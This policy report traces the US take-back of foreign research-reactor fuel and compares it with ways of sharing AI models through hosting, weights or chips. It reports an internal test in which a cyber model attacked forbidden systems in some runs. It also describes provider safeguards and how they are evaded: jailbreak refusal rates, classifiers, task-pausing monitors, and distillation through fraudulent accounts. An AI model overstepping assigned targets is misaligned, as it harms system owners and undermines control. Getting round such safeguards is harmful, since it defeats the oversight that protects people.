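For about twenty years, the Off-Site Fuels Policy let research-reactor operators that had bought American fuel pay the United States to take it back. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) links the policy to sales after 1964, while GAO dates the returns from 1968. The dates are compatible because fuel sold in 1964 would have spent some years in a reactor and a cooling pool before its return.

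The operator sent its spent fuel to the Savannah River Site, a plant in South Carolina that made material for nuclear weapons. The plant reprocessed the fuel to recover the uranium and stored the waste. In March 1994 GAO reported that the operator had paid $1,000 a kilogram and received credit toward new HEU fuel. The price was low because Savannah River was already reprocessing for the weapons program, so a small extra batch added little cost.

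The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004) notes that the sales did not require buyers to return the fuel. An owner could therefore decide by comparing the cost of shipping it to South Carolina with the cost of leaving it in the pool. GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability To Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) warned that charges and shipping costs might be discouraging some countries from returning their fuel.

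### The bargain over low-enriched fuel

Take-back gained a second purpose in 1978, when the United States began a program to persuade research reactors to switch from HEU to LEU. Operators had little reason of their own to agree, because reactors could run fewer tests on LEU, the fuel cycle cost more, and some operators ran into licensing problems. According to the Department of Energy, they made clear from the beginning that they would convert only if the United States kept accepting their spent fuel. In 1986 the United States began to accept spent LEU fuel as well.

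The program included 41 foreign reactors of at least one megawatt that used American fuel. By January 1994, 12 of them had converted fully and three partially. Another 12 were taking steps that could lead to conversion.

The United States asked less of its own reactor operators than of foreign ones. GAO found that the department was still leasing HEU fuel to 35 American university reactors in 1994, and only five of them had converted. Another 22 had enough HEU for the rest of their working lives and no plans to convert. The department's own four research reactors also ran on HEU. Foreign operators therefore bore the burden of a policy that their supplier had barely applied at home, and take-back was the main thing they got in return.

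### Why the policy lapsed

The department let its policy of taking fuel back expire, in 1988 for HEU fuel and in 1992 for LEU fuel. It had concluded that it could not renew the policy without first studying the environmental effects, as American law requires for major federal actions. An agency can write a short assessment and go ahead if it finds no significant impact. Otherwise it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which takes years.

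The department first tried to avoid preparing a full environmental impact statement. In February 1991 it published a shorter assessment that proposed a finding of no significant impact. Environmental groups objected, and other members of the public called for a full statement. According to a department official, nobody followed up on the assessment until April 1992. That month, the department announced that it would phase out reprocessing and began an internal review of the fuels policy. It did not decide to prepare the full statement until mid-1993, five years after it had stopped accepting HEU.

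The end of reprocessing made the storage problem worse. Savannah River had dissolved the fuel it received, but now each element would have to stay in a pool or dry store until the country had somewhere to bury it. The site had room for about 2,356 elements, and the department expected up to about 15,000. To save space for foreign fuel, the department asked eight American universities to postpone converting their reactors and keep their old fuel.

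By weight, the foreign fuel made up less than a tenth of one percent of the waste the United States had to deal with. GAO put the 15,000 elements at about 75 metric tons, compared with roughly 96,000 metric tons of spent fuel and other waste that the country would need to dispose of by 2020. But the foreign fuel still had to enter through some port and be stored in some state. When the department published its draft statement in 1995, about 900 people attended 17 public hearings, and some 5,040 written comments came in. People worried about terrorism, fires on board ship and casks lost at sea. Some asked why the United States should take waste from wealthy allies that could manage their own.

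Public opposition made a full statement necessary, but it explains only part of the delay. The department did little about the objections for more than a year after the 1991 assessment, while foreign operators kept warning that their pools were filling up.

### Two shipments to Scotland

The Belgian reactor BR2, at Mol, was one of those running out of space. In October 1992 its representatives wrote to the Secretary of Energy that the department might be reneging on its obligations and that they were considering reprocessing. The reactor's director general wrote again in September 1993. Belgian licensing authorities had found the storage pool overloaded, and the reactor would have to shut down unless 144 spent elements were removed by the end of the year so that repairs could begin. He was negotiating with AEA Technology, a British government organization that reprocessed research-reactor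 fuel at Dounreay in Scotland, but offered to reconsider if the department firmly guaranteed by October 1 that it would take the fuel.

The department did not reply, and officials later told GAO they had been too busy drafting an environmental assessment. BR2's operator signed the contract with AEA Technology.

On October 26 the Secretary of Energy invoked emergency provisions that allowed the department to accept the 144 elements before finishing its environmental review. The department offered BR2's operator a price below the department's own costs and up to $600,000 toward the fee for canceling the Scottish contract. The operator declined. American officials said the British authorities had pressed the operator to honor the contract.

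The price mattered because the old one no longer reflected what take-back cost. In GAO's estimate, an average element weighed about 5 kilograms, so BR2's shipment would have weighed roughly 720 kilograms. A preliminary estimate of the full cost of storage and disposal was $3,500 a kilogram:

| Price per kilogram | Charge for 720 kg |
|---|---|
| $1,000, the old charge | $720,000 |
| $3,500, the estimated full cost | $2,520,000 |

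Elements vary a good deal in weight, so these totals show only the scale of the increase.

A German operator also sent 132 elements to Dounreay in the autumn of 1993. German law did not allow a reactor to run without a firm plan for its spent fuel, and for years German operators had satisfied the authorities by citing the American policy of taking it back. After the policy lapsed, that argument became harder to make each year. Reprocessing the 132 elements would yield 16 kilograms of HEU, which the operator offered to sell to the United States. The department at first said it could not afford to buy the HEU, but later reconsidered.

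The choice of Dounreay also threatened the conversion program. The plant was the only one available for research-reactor fuel at the time, and it accepted HEU but not LEU, so operators who relied on it had to keep using HEU. The department acknowledged that reactors that had already converted might switch back, perhaps with fuel from Russia.

GAO did not report that any of them had done so. BR2 could not have converted in 1993 because no suitable LEU fuel existed for it. The operators also had a financial interest in making the danger sound serious, since they wanted cheap disposal. There is firm evidence that the lapse led to the reprocessing of 276 elements and damaged the department's credibility. In November 1993, BR2's director general wrote that his board might stop considering return a viable option if no fuel was shipped to the United States in 1994.

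A lease would not have solved the problem. Japan's 1956 lease required it to deliver fuel to an American port, but that requirement would have been useless if the American government could not accept the delivery. On a literal reading of the lease, Japan would have kept paying the use charge while it waited. The environmental review that held up fuel from Belgium would presumably have held up leased fuel too.

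### Emergency shipments and a new program

In January 1994, officials from the Energy and State Departments visited 11 reactors in Europe and Australia. The operators had asked the United States to take 970 fuel elements before the full environmental study was finished. The officials concluded that nine European reactors urgently needed to send 359. The Energy Department proposed to accept 448, because the 16 casks needed for the shipments could hold that many. It completed a short assessment of the plan in April 1994, and a limited number of shipments followed.

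The full program took effect in May 1996. The Department of Energy agreed to accept up to about 22,700 spent elements from 41 countries, containing about 19.2 metric tons of heavy metal, nearly all of it uranium. That weight cannot be compared directly with GAO's 75 tons, which was the weight of whole elements. The department also agreed to take 0.6 tons of target material, the uranium that reactors irradiate to make medical isotopes.

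The main terms were:

- The department accepted fuel that reactors discharged within ten years of the start date, as well as older fuel already in storage. Operators had thirteen years to ship it, because the last elements would need time to cool.
- A reactor that could convert to LEU had to agree to do so. The department would not take fuel from one that refused, or from any reactor that started up after the program began.
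- An operator with both kinds of spent fuel normally had to send the HEU first.
- Fresh HEU also qualified. It is easier to steal than spent fuel because people can handle it without heavy shielding.
- High-income countries paid a fee. The United States paid the full cost for everyone else, including transport.

The United States took title to the fuel, and took on the cost of storing it, only after crews unloaded it at an American port, or at the border if it came from Canada. Under the old leases, the United States had owned the fuel while it was still abroad.

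The department made several concessions to the communities that would handle the shipments. It chose the naval weapons stations at Charleston, South Carolina, and Concord, California, as ports, and planned to carry up to eight casks per ship to reduce the number of voyages. It agreed to seek rail transport, which local people preferred, and to help pay for emergency services. In Idaho, which would store about one ton of the fuel, a court settlement limited the department to 61 foreign shipments before the end of 2000. Before any could begin, the department had to notify the governor, and the Secretary of Energy had to certify that national security and nonproliferation required it.

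### A temporary promise

The department did not want to become the permanent disposal site for the world's research-reactor fuel. It considered accepting HEU indefinitely but rejected the idea because other countries would then have little reason to develop their own disposal sites. It also considered a five-year program but thought this would give operators too little time to find other solutions. It settled on ten years, which was supposed to keep the operators cooperating while still making them prepare for the program to end.

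This plan depended on a technical solution that was not ready in time. One of the LEU fuels the American conversion program developed was hard to reprocess, so reactors that had adopted it at American urging had few ways to dispose of it. In 2003 operators in Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden asked for more time. The Secretary of Energy announced in April 2004 that he intended to extend the program, and the department moved the last date for shipments from 2009 to 2019. The United States has continued to remove some material since then, including from Venezuela in 2026.

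The fees were low by design. GAO reported in November 2004 that the department charged high-income countries up to $4,500 a kilogram for HEU and between $3,750 and $4,500 for LEU, depending on the destination. It had not changed these limits since 1996. Through fiscal year 2004, it had collected $97.3 million in fees, about 84% of the $116.1 million it had spent. That spending did not include permanent disposal or some storage costs. The department expected to send the fuel to a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the United States has never opened.

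GAO suggested charging less for HEU, to attract the more dangerous material, and more for LEU. But the higher LEU fee would fall on the operators who had done what the United States asked.

### Who sent fuel back?

By the time of that report, 11 of the 34 countries with eligible HEU had returned all of it. Japan had sent back 537 kilograms, more than half of everything the United States had recovered. Twelve of the remaining 23 countries had signed contracts to return their HEU or were making other arrangements. The Netherlands had built a facility to store spent fuel for a hundred years. A Belgian operator was sending its fuel to France, where the reprocessing plant diluted the recovered HEU to LEU. From the American point of view, this was much better than the separated HEU that Dounreay had produced.

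The other 11 countries had no plan to return everything. Reactors in Jamaica and Mexico had enough HEU to run for many years, and replacing it with LEU would have meant buying new fuel while the old fuel still worked. An Austrian university wanted to return its HEU but could not afford the transport. Israel's operators were interested in converting, but Nuclear Suppliers Group export rules barred other countries from selling Israel the LEU it would need.

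Iran and Pakistan had already converted their reactors and no longer needed the HEU. American diplomats asked informally about getting it back, without success. A State Department official thought success would require a political breakthrough. The program worked best with friendly governments whose operators needed storage space, and these were generally not the governments the United States feared would build a bomb.

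The United States had not forced anyone to return fuel by other means either. Officials told GAO in 2011 that the government had never exercised the right of return in its agreements for cooperation.

### How much highly enriched uranium stayed abroad?

The records behind successive audits were poor. GAO's 1982 review had already found that the department's computer system for tracking HEU exports was incomplete and inaccurate, partly because staff had not used information readily available inside the department. The audits also counted different things, so the later figures are easiest to read alongside the scope of each.

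| Quantity of HEU | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 kg | Exports to research reactors in 34 countries that fell within the 1996 program | GAO, 2004 |
| 914 kg | Returned under the program by 2004, weighed after use | GAO, 2004 |
| 12,300 kg | Exports outside the program, from the Inspector General's audit | GAO, 2004 |
| About 17,500 kg | Estimated total exports | GAO, 2011 |
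| 12,400 kg | Part of that total not eligible for return | GAO, 2011 |
| More than 1,240 kg | Removed to the United States by 2011 | GAO, 2011 |
| More than 3,500 kg | Held at 11 key sites that American inspectors had not visited in over 20 years | GAO, 2015 |

It would be a mistake to subtract the returns from the exports and call the difference missing. Fuel loses uranium in use, and the 914 kilograms returned by 2004 had weighed 1,159 kilograms when new. Measured that way, the program had recovered about 23% of the eligible exports in its first eight years:

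1,159 kg / 5,000 kg ≈ 23%

The Inspector General expected it to recover about half eventually. The 17,500-kilogram figure is even less certain, because GAO describes it in one place as the total exported and in another as the amount remaining overseas in January 1993.

Most of the material outside the program was ineligible because the United States had no way to dispose of it. The program accepted only certain fuels, mainly aluminum-based elements and fuel for TRIGA reactors, a common American design. In 2011, officials said more than 10,000 kilograms of the ineligible HEU was in other kinds of fuel from special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan. About 2,000 kilograms more was mainly in Euratom countries. The officials considered all of this material either adequately protected or still in use.

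That judgment was hard to check. According to export records, 12 foreign facilities had received enough HEU to need the strictest level of protection under IAEA guidelines, but American teams had never visited them. National Security Council staff told GAO that some wealthy countries might have security weaknesses. Four years later the department had identified more American HEU abroad but had not finished ranking it by vulnerability.

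Some of the HEU that the United States could not trace had already been diluted. In 2013, the department reported that it had confirmed what happened to 1,240 kilograms of American uranium at Dounreay. The plant had diluted almost all of it to LEU in the 1980s and 1990s. The department tried to count this toward its 2009–2013 target for removing or disposing of material, but GAO refused to credit it because the dilution had happened long before.

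Even without Dounreay, the department beat that target. It spent $531 million, or about $330,000 a kilogram, to remove or dispose of 1,616 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, including material that other countries had supplied. The countries holding the material still had to agree to give it up, and one had refused American help with security at its reactor for nine years before all its HEU left.

### Soviet and Russian returns

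The Soviet Union normally required buyers of its power reactor fuel to return it after use, which the United States had never done. Customers in Eastern Europe sent their spent fuel back, as did Finland from its Soviet-designed plant at Loviisa. The Soviet government kept the plutonium and the waste, and did not have to persuade local communities at public hearings.

The arrangement weakened when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia restricted imports of foreign nuclear waste and asked customers to pay more. It was still willing to take Finland's fuel, but in 1994 the Finnish parliament changed the law to require disposal of the country's nuclear waste at home, and shipments stopped in 1996.

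Russia changed its law in 2001 to allow imports of foreign spent fuel for storage and reprocessing, despite strong public opposition. In February 2005 it signed an agreement with Iran to supply fuel for the power reactor it was building at Bushehr, which Iran would return after use. Russia had refused to deliver the first load without this agreement. Russia has continued to use taking back spent fuel as a selling point for its reactors. Bangladesh, for example, agreed in 2017 to send spent fuel from its Russian-built plant at Rooppur to Russia.

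For research reactors, by contrast, the United States paid for a program to return Russian-supplied HEU. GAO counted 14 countries in the program, including Vietnam, Libya and several former Soviet republics. By late 2004, five countries had sent back about 100 kilograms of fresh HEU, but none had yet returned spent fuel through the program.

The obstacles were similar to those in the United States. Russia planned a separate environmental assessment for each shipment of spent fuel. The United States and Uzbekistan agreed in March 2002 to start work on one, but more than two years later the Russian government had not completed the assessment. Russia put the cost of that shipment at $5.7 million, while a typical shipment of fresh fuel cost about $400,000. Russia would not agree to a fixed price for later shipments of spent fuel.

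Some customers were also reluctant to return fuel. A Russian official said Belarus had no intention of returning its fresh HEU. Germany planned to dispose of its Russian-supplied spent fuel at home, partly because of doubts that Russia could keep it secure.

### Does take-back depend on the supplier's own public?

The United States stopped accepting fuel because of its own environmental law and lack of storage, while foreign operators were asking it to continue. To start again, it needed the consent of ports and states that gained little from the program. This record gives a fairly strong reason to think that a government offering take-back for decades must keep persuading its own people to accept the fuel, in a decision where the foreign customer has no vote.

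But public acceptance is only part of the explanation. The government resumed take-back in 1996, although Americans were no more willing to accept foreign spent fuel than before, because the quantity was small, the security benefit was clear, and it offered local concessions. Cost also mattered. Take-back was cheap while Savannah River was reprocessing for weapons and became expensive when that work ended. Unlike the United States, Russia has commercial reasons to take fuel back, because it still has a reprocessing industry that can use the fuel and a state reactor company seeking export orders.

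In February 2006, President George W. Bush's administration tried to revive take-back on a much larger scale by proposing the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. A group of supplier countries would lease fuel to other countries' power reactors and take it back after use. In exchange, the customers would agree not to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. The American part relied on new reprocessing plants and reactors at home to handle the returned fuel. Congress was reluctant to pay for them, and in 2009 the Department of Energy canceled the environmental study they required. The United States still had no permanent disposal site for the spent fuel from its own power reactors, which made it difficult to offer disposal to other countries.

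## How can AI be shared without handing over the model?

A company can offer hosted access from its own data centers, run its model in a data center in the customer's country, give the customer a copy of the weights, publish the weights for everyone, or supply only chips.

Weights are easy to carry once somebody has them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

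### Ways of delivering AI

| Delivery | Who can read requests | Who can change the model | Who can limit its use | Who can cut access | Who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted in the provider's own data centers | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hosted in the recipient's country, run by the provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider or host government | Provider, or possibly someone who seizes the machines |
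| Weights on the recipient's machines, under contract | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient, within the contract | Recipient; the provider can only end the contract | Recipient, even if the contract forbids it |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies spread | Anyone |
| Rented chips | Renter, and perhaps the chips' owner | Renter | Chips' owner, through the rental terms | Chips' owner | Renter |
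| Sold chips | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, within any export license | Nobody, after delivery | Buyer |

In the last two rows, the model is whichever one the customer trains or obtains elsewhere.

Customers usually reach a hosted model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The provider can replace the model behind the API at any time. It may promise not to read requests, but they still pass through its machines.

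A data center in the recipient's country can keep data under local law while the provider's staff run the model. But the host government controls the site and could seize the machines. Encrypting the stored weights would make a seizure less useful, though the machines have to decrypt them to run the model.

A defense ministry might insist on its own copy so that no outsider sees its requests. The provider would then have no logs to check for breaches of contract. It could demand audits, sue, or withhold newer versions. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that hide data from the machine's operator, might let the ministry run the model without seeing its weights. But the ministry would have the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

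### How a hosted service controls use

OpenAI used most of these controls when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model widely but reserved its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

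A request to a hosted model passes through several layers of control:

1. **Customer checks.** Astra was not available on OpenAI's free tier or cheapest paid plan, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Daybreak, the company's program for cyber defenders, asks for much more. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* lists identity verification, continuous monitoring and, from September 1, physical security keys for logging in.
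2. **Permitted uses.** Daybreak customers sign a binding agreement. Security companies can build the models into their own products, but their customers do not automatically get direct access.
3. **Refusals.** OpenAI trains the model to turn down harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.
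4. **Filtering.** Separate programs called classifiers look for signs of misuse, including in the model's internal activity. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and can look for patterns across several conversations.
5. **Logs.** The provider can keep requests and answers and study them later. OpenAI's rival Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable 5 model so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it admits has costs with customers.
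6. **Metering.** Providers count use so they can bill for it, and the same count lets them set quotas. In January 2025 Google capped free API use of one model at 50 requests a day.
7. **Suspension.** A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. Users of OpenAI's own apps may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. The provider can also close an account or withdraw the model altogether.

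These layers partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, so OpenAI needs filters as well as refusals. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the successful ones quickly.

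Quotas need customer checks behind them for a similar reason. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website and a weak source, reports that Anthropic accused operators tied to a Chinese AI lab, Alibaba's Qwen, of running 28.8 million conversations through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 1,150 conversations per account. Even with a quota of 50 a day, the accounts could have run that many in:

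28,800,000 / (25,000 × 50) ≈ 23 days

Someone who collects that many answers can use them for distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Hosting therefore protects the weights better than the abilities.

The controls also hinder honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

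### Different abilities for different customers

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, such as finding a flaw in a program. A filter strict enough for the public therefore blocks much of a defender's work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. In response, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research, including testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

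OpenAI first limited access to Astra to a small test group, which it declined to name. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot expand access in stages like this, or change its mind after watching the first users.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research and released in November to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, these customers' API requests must come from approved networks, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use the model.

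OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stay within its assigned targets by surrounding a difficult task with systems that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, the model attacked a forbidden system in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous cyber model. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it included the instructions. Because OpenAI designed the test, the result is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be.

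Other providers have adopted similar arrangements. Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, and Anthropic reorganized its verification program into three tiers in October. Anthropic had already offered one underlying model as two products. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a more limited group.

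OpenAI also plans to share AI internationally through tiered access. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access, training and support, starting with American water systems, power grids, local governments and other defenders short of money. OpenAI reported in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that the existing membership was 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. It also said there that it intended to extend the subsidies to partner countries within weeks, which would give them powerful cyber tools without handing over the models.

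### Proposals for international sharing

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, considered how poorer countries could gain more from AI. They sorted the options into three groups:

- Sharing the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.
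- Sharing access to finished systems through apps, APIs or open weights.
- Sharing the money, for example through a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue.

Price is one obstacle to hosted access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That is 21% of the average annual income in a country at the top of the low-income range ($1,145). Dennis and colleagues suggest lower prices for some users, public subsidies and export finance. Export finance already exists on a small scale. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorized nearly $8 million to help countries buy access to American AI.

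They also see advantages in subsidizing rented computing power rather than chip purchases. The recipient avoids a large investment in hardware that is hard to resell, and the donor can adjust the amount as needs change. A donor can pay for direct use of the hardware, which suits skilled developers who want to build their own models, or for a simpler service with ready-made tools.

The choice depends on what the recipient wants. A subsidized API can help a health ministry offer better services soon, but it gives the country little say in how the technology develops. Chips and training offer more independence but also a greater risk that someone will use them to build harmful systems. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, while governments negotiate more ambitious ones. They also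 warn that powerful countries could use shared access to pressure recipients.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) begins with security concerns and borrows more directly from nuclear institutions. He proposes an international agency that would share AI's benefits and monitor safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. He also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most powerful models at heavily protected sites.

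Members of a joint AI project could all connect to a model in central data centers, or each could hold a copy of the weights. Central hosting leaves fewer places to protect and lets the project correct or withdraw the model. A copy would give each member secure access of its own, which matters if that member does not trust the host to keep the service running.

Every copy also adds a place from which somebody could steal the weights. Suppose the chance of a theft is 2% a year at each site, a number made up for illustration, and that thefts at different sites are independent. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

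1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

A single theft is enough to lose control of the model, because the thief can copy the file again. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates. If members' security is no better, central hosting is much safer than giving them the weights. As a compromise, the project could run data centers in member countries, so that members could keep their data within their borders while the project's staff guarded the weights.

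### The case for open weights

Open weights give recipients the most freedom. Dennis and colleagues point out that developers can adapt an open model to local needs without paying for access, which makes building applications cheaper in poorer countries. India's government has made applications based on open models central to its IndiaAI program. A ministry can run an open model on its own machines without showing its requests to a foreign company, and no provider can later withdraw the ministry's copy.

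Open weights can make even hosted access less dependent on a single provider. Running an open model still takes chips and electricity, but a user who has neither can rent the model from any company that hosts it and switch to another company if the price rises.

The argument against publishing the most capable models is that doing so removes almost every control a hosted service has. Nobody checks the customers or keeps central logs, and users with some technical skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one. If a model like Astra were published, any attacker with enough computing power could use the cyber functions that OpenAI tried to reserve for vetted testers.

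The case for open weights is strongest when a model adds little to what attackers can already do. It weakens as a model gets better at finding and exploiting flaws, even though defenders would benefit from the same ability. Publishing an older model may do little harm once similar ones are widely available.

### Keeping a hold on chips

Controls on hardware also affect who can use open or stolen weights. They may be easier to enforce than controls on files, because chips are physical and few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

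Renting out chips is the simplest way to keep control of them, and it is already common. The owner keeps the machines and can end the customer's access. But the owner may not know what the customer is computing, and a customer who trains a model on rented chips can keep the weights when the rental ends.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of control for chips that a buyer owns. Belfield would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry. Suppliers would then record every transfer, and auditors would check chips at random. Later, built-in features could help verify where the chips are and how their owners use them.

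One way to check location is to time a message. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

(300 km × 10) / 2 = 1,500 km

Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away, so a smuggler cannot use them to fake a nearby location. But the method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another machine. It also shows only where the chip is and cannot bring it back.

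An expiring license would give the seller more control. The chip would need a new signed code periodically, perhaps every month or after a set amount of computation, and would slow down or stop without one. This would be the closest equivalent to the return date in a fuel lease, although the buyer would keep the chip. A stolen signing key could defeat the system, and a mistake by the seller could shut down computers that pose no threat, such as a hospital's.

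Belfield also describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

All of this assumes that powerful AI will still need large concentrations of advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made those concentrations less important.

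### American policy on AI exports

The United States promotes AI exports while restricting some of the technology. Its main promotional effort is the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department set up under Executive Order 14320. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages that American officials could offer to foreign buyers.

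Under the American AI Exports Program, each export package must cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that hardware with at least 51% American content by value is presumed to meet the domestic-content test. Foreign companies can take part unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Selected groups may receive faster export-license review and help with federal financing. The model layer, "AI models and systems", could be supplied as hosted access or as a copy of the weights.

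Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, 2026). In November the department announced the first 33 packages (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). The department planned to open applications for specific foreign deals on November 30. A group formed for one deal needs to supply only the layers that deal requires.

Chip export rules depend on the buyer as well as the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, confirmed in May 2026 that companies need a license to send advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, even at a site in another country. The United Arab Emirates received easier export terms in July, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS still approves each entity's access to advanced chips there individually.

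In January 2025, BIS issued a broad rule that required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. BIS has not enforced the rule's new requirements since May 2025.

Hosted access had seemed to fall outside export controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls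 the order unprecedented and notes that a bill pending in Congress would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The bill suggests that at least some lawmakers thought existing law fell short.

The order also showed that customer checks can restrict access only by characteristics the provider has recorded. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data.

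On June 26 the department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had accepted conditions. A customer with staff in Canada had already sued to overturn the order. With the controls lifted, a court may see less reason to decide whether hosted access counts as an export.

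The government has also influenced releases without ordering anything. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, created a voluntary process in which developers can give officials up to 30 days to examine an advanced model before release. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the process is when the government can impose export controls at short notice.

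## Where does a hosted AI service resemble leased fuel, and where does it differ?

Under both a fuel lease and a hosted AI service, the supplier keeps ownership and charges for use. But a fuel lease puts the uranium in the borrower's building, while a hosted model stays on the provider's machines. The table's example of a fuel lease is Japan's general lease of 1961, from The World and Japan Database.

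| Term | Leased fuel | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Title | United States | Provider |
| Possession | Borrower | Provider |
| Permitted use | Lease and agreement set limits; inspectors checked afterwards | Terms of service set limits; provider can refuse a request before answering |
| Charges | Yearly percentage of the fuel's value, plus any fuel lost or used up | Subscription, or a price per request |
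| Accounting | Borrower's reports and the AEC's account | Provider's own logs |
| By-products | Plutonium, which left in the spent fuel | Answers, which the customer keeps |
| Recall | AEC could demand the fuel, but the borrower had to ship it | Provider closes the account |
| Return | Borrower no longer had the fuel | Customer has no weights to return |

### Possession

A hosted AI service is more like selling what a reactor produces than leasing its fuel. A foreign hospital that buys medical isotopes from an American reactor benefits from the uranium without holding any. If relations break down, the reactor's owner can stop deliveries and has no fuel to recover. Similarly, a customer of a hosted model receives its outputs without holding its weights, so the provider can end access and has no weights to recover.

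A hosted AI service avoids the main weakness of fuel leases, which is that the supplier may be unable to recover the fuel. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States could not have collected its fuel from Tehran, whatever the contract said about title. An AI provider can close an account without having to ship anything, wait for fuel to cool or get the consent of the customer's government.

Accounting also works differently. The AEC knew who had its fuel because a government had signed for it, but it relied on that government's records to know how much was left. An AI provider can count every request exactly, but the person behind an account may have lied about who they are.

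Secret resale is harder to catch with a hosted model than with leased fuel. Japan could not assign its 1961 lease to anyone else without the AEC's written approval. If it had secretly passed on some of the uranium, its stocks would have come up short. A customer who secretly resells access to a hosted model leaves no shortage, and the provider sees only an unusually busy account.

The charges for leased fuel and hosted AI are only partly alike. Japan paid the use charge whether or not its reactors were running, and paid separately for the uranium it used up. Answering a question doesn't use up a model's weights. The customer mostly pays for electricity and time on the provider's chips, so the nearest equivalent to the AEC's use charge is the rent on a chip, which the renter owes even when the chip is idle.

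### Why returning weights means little

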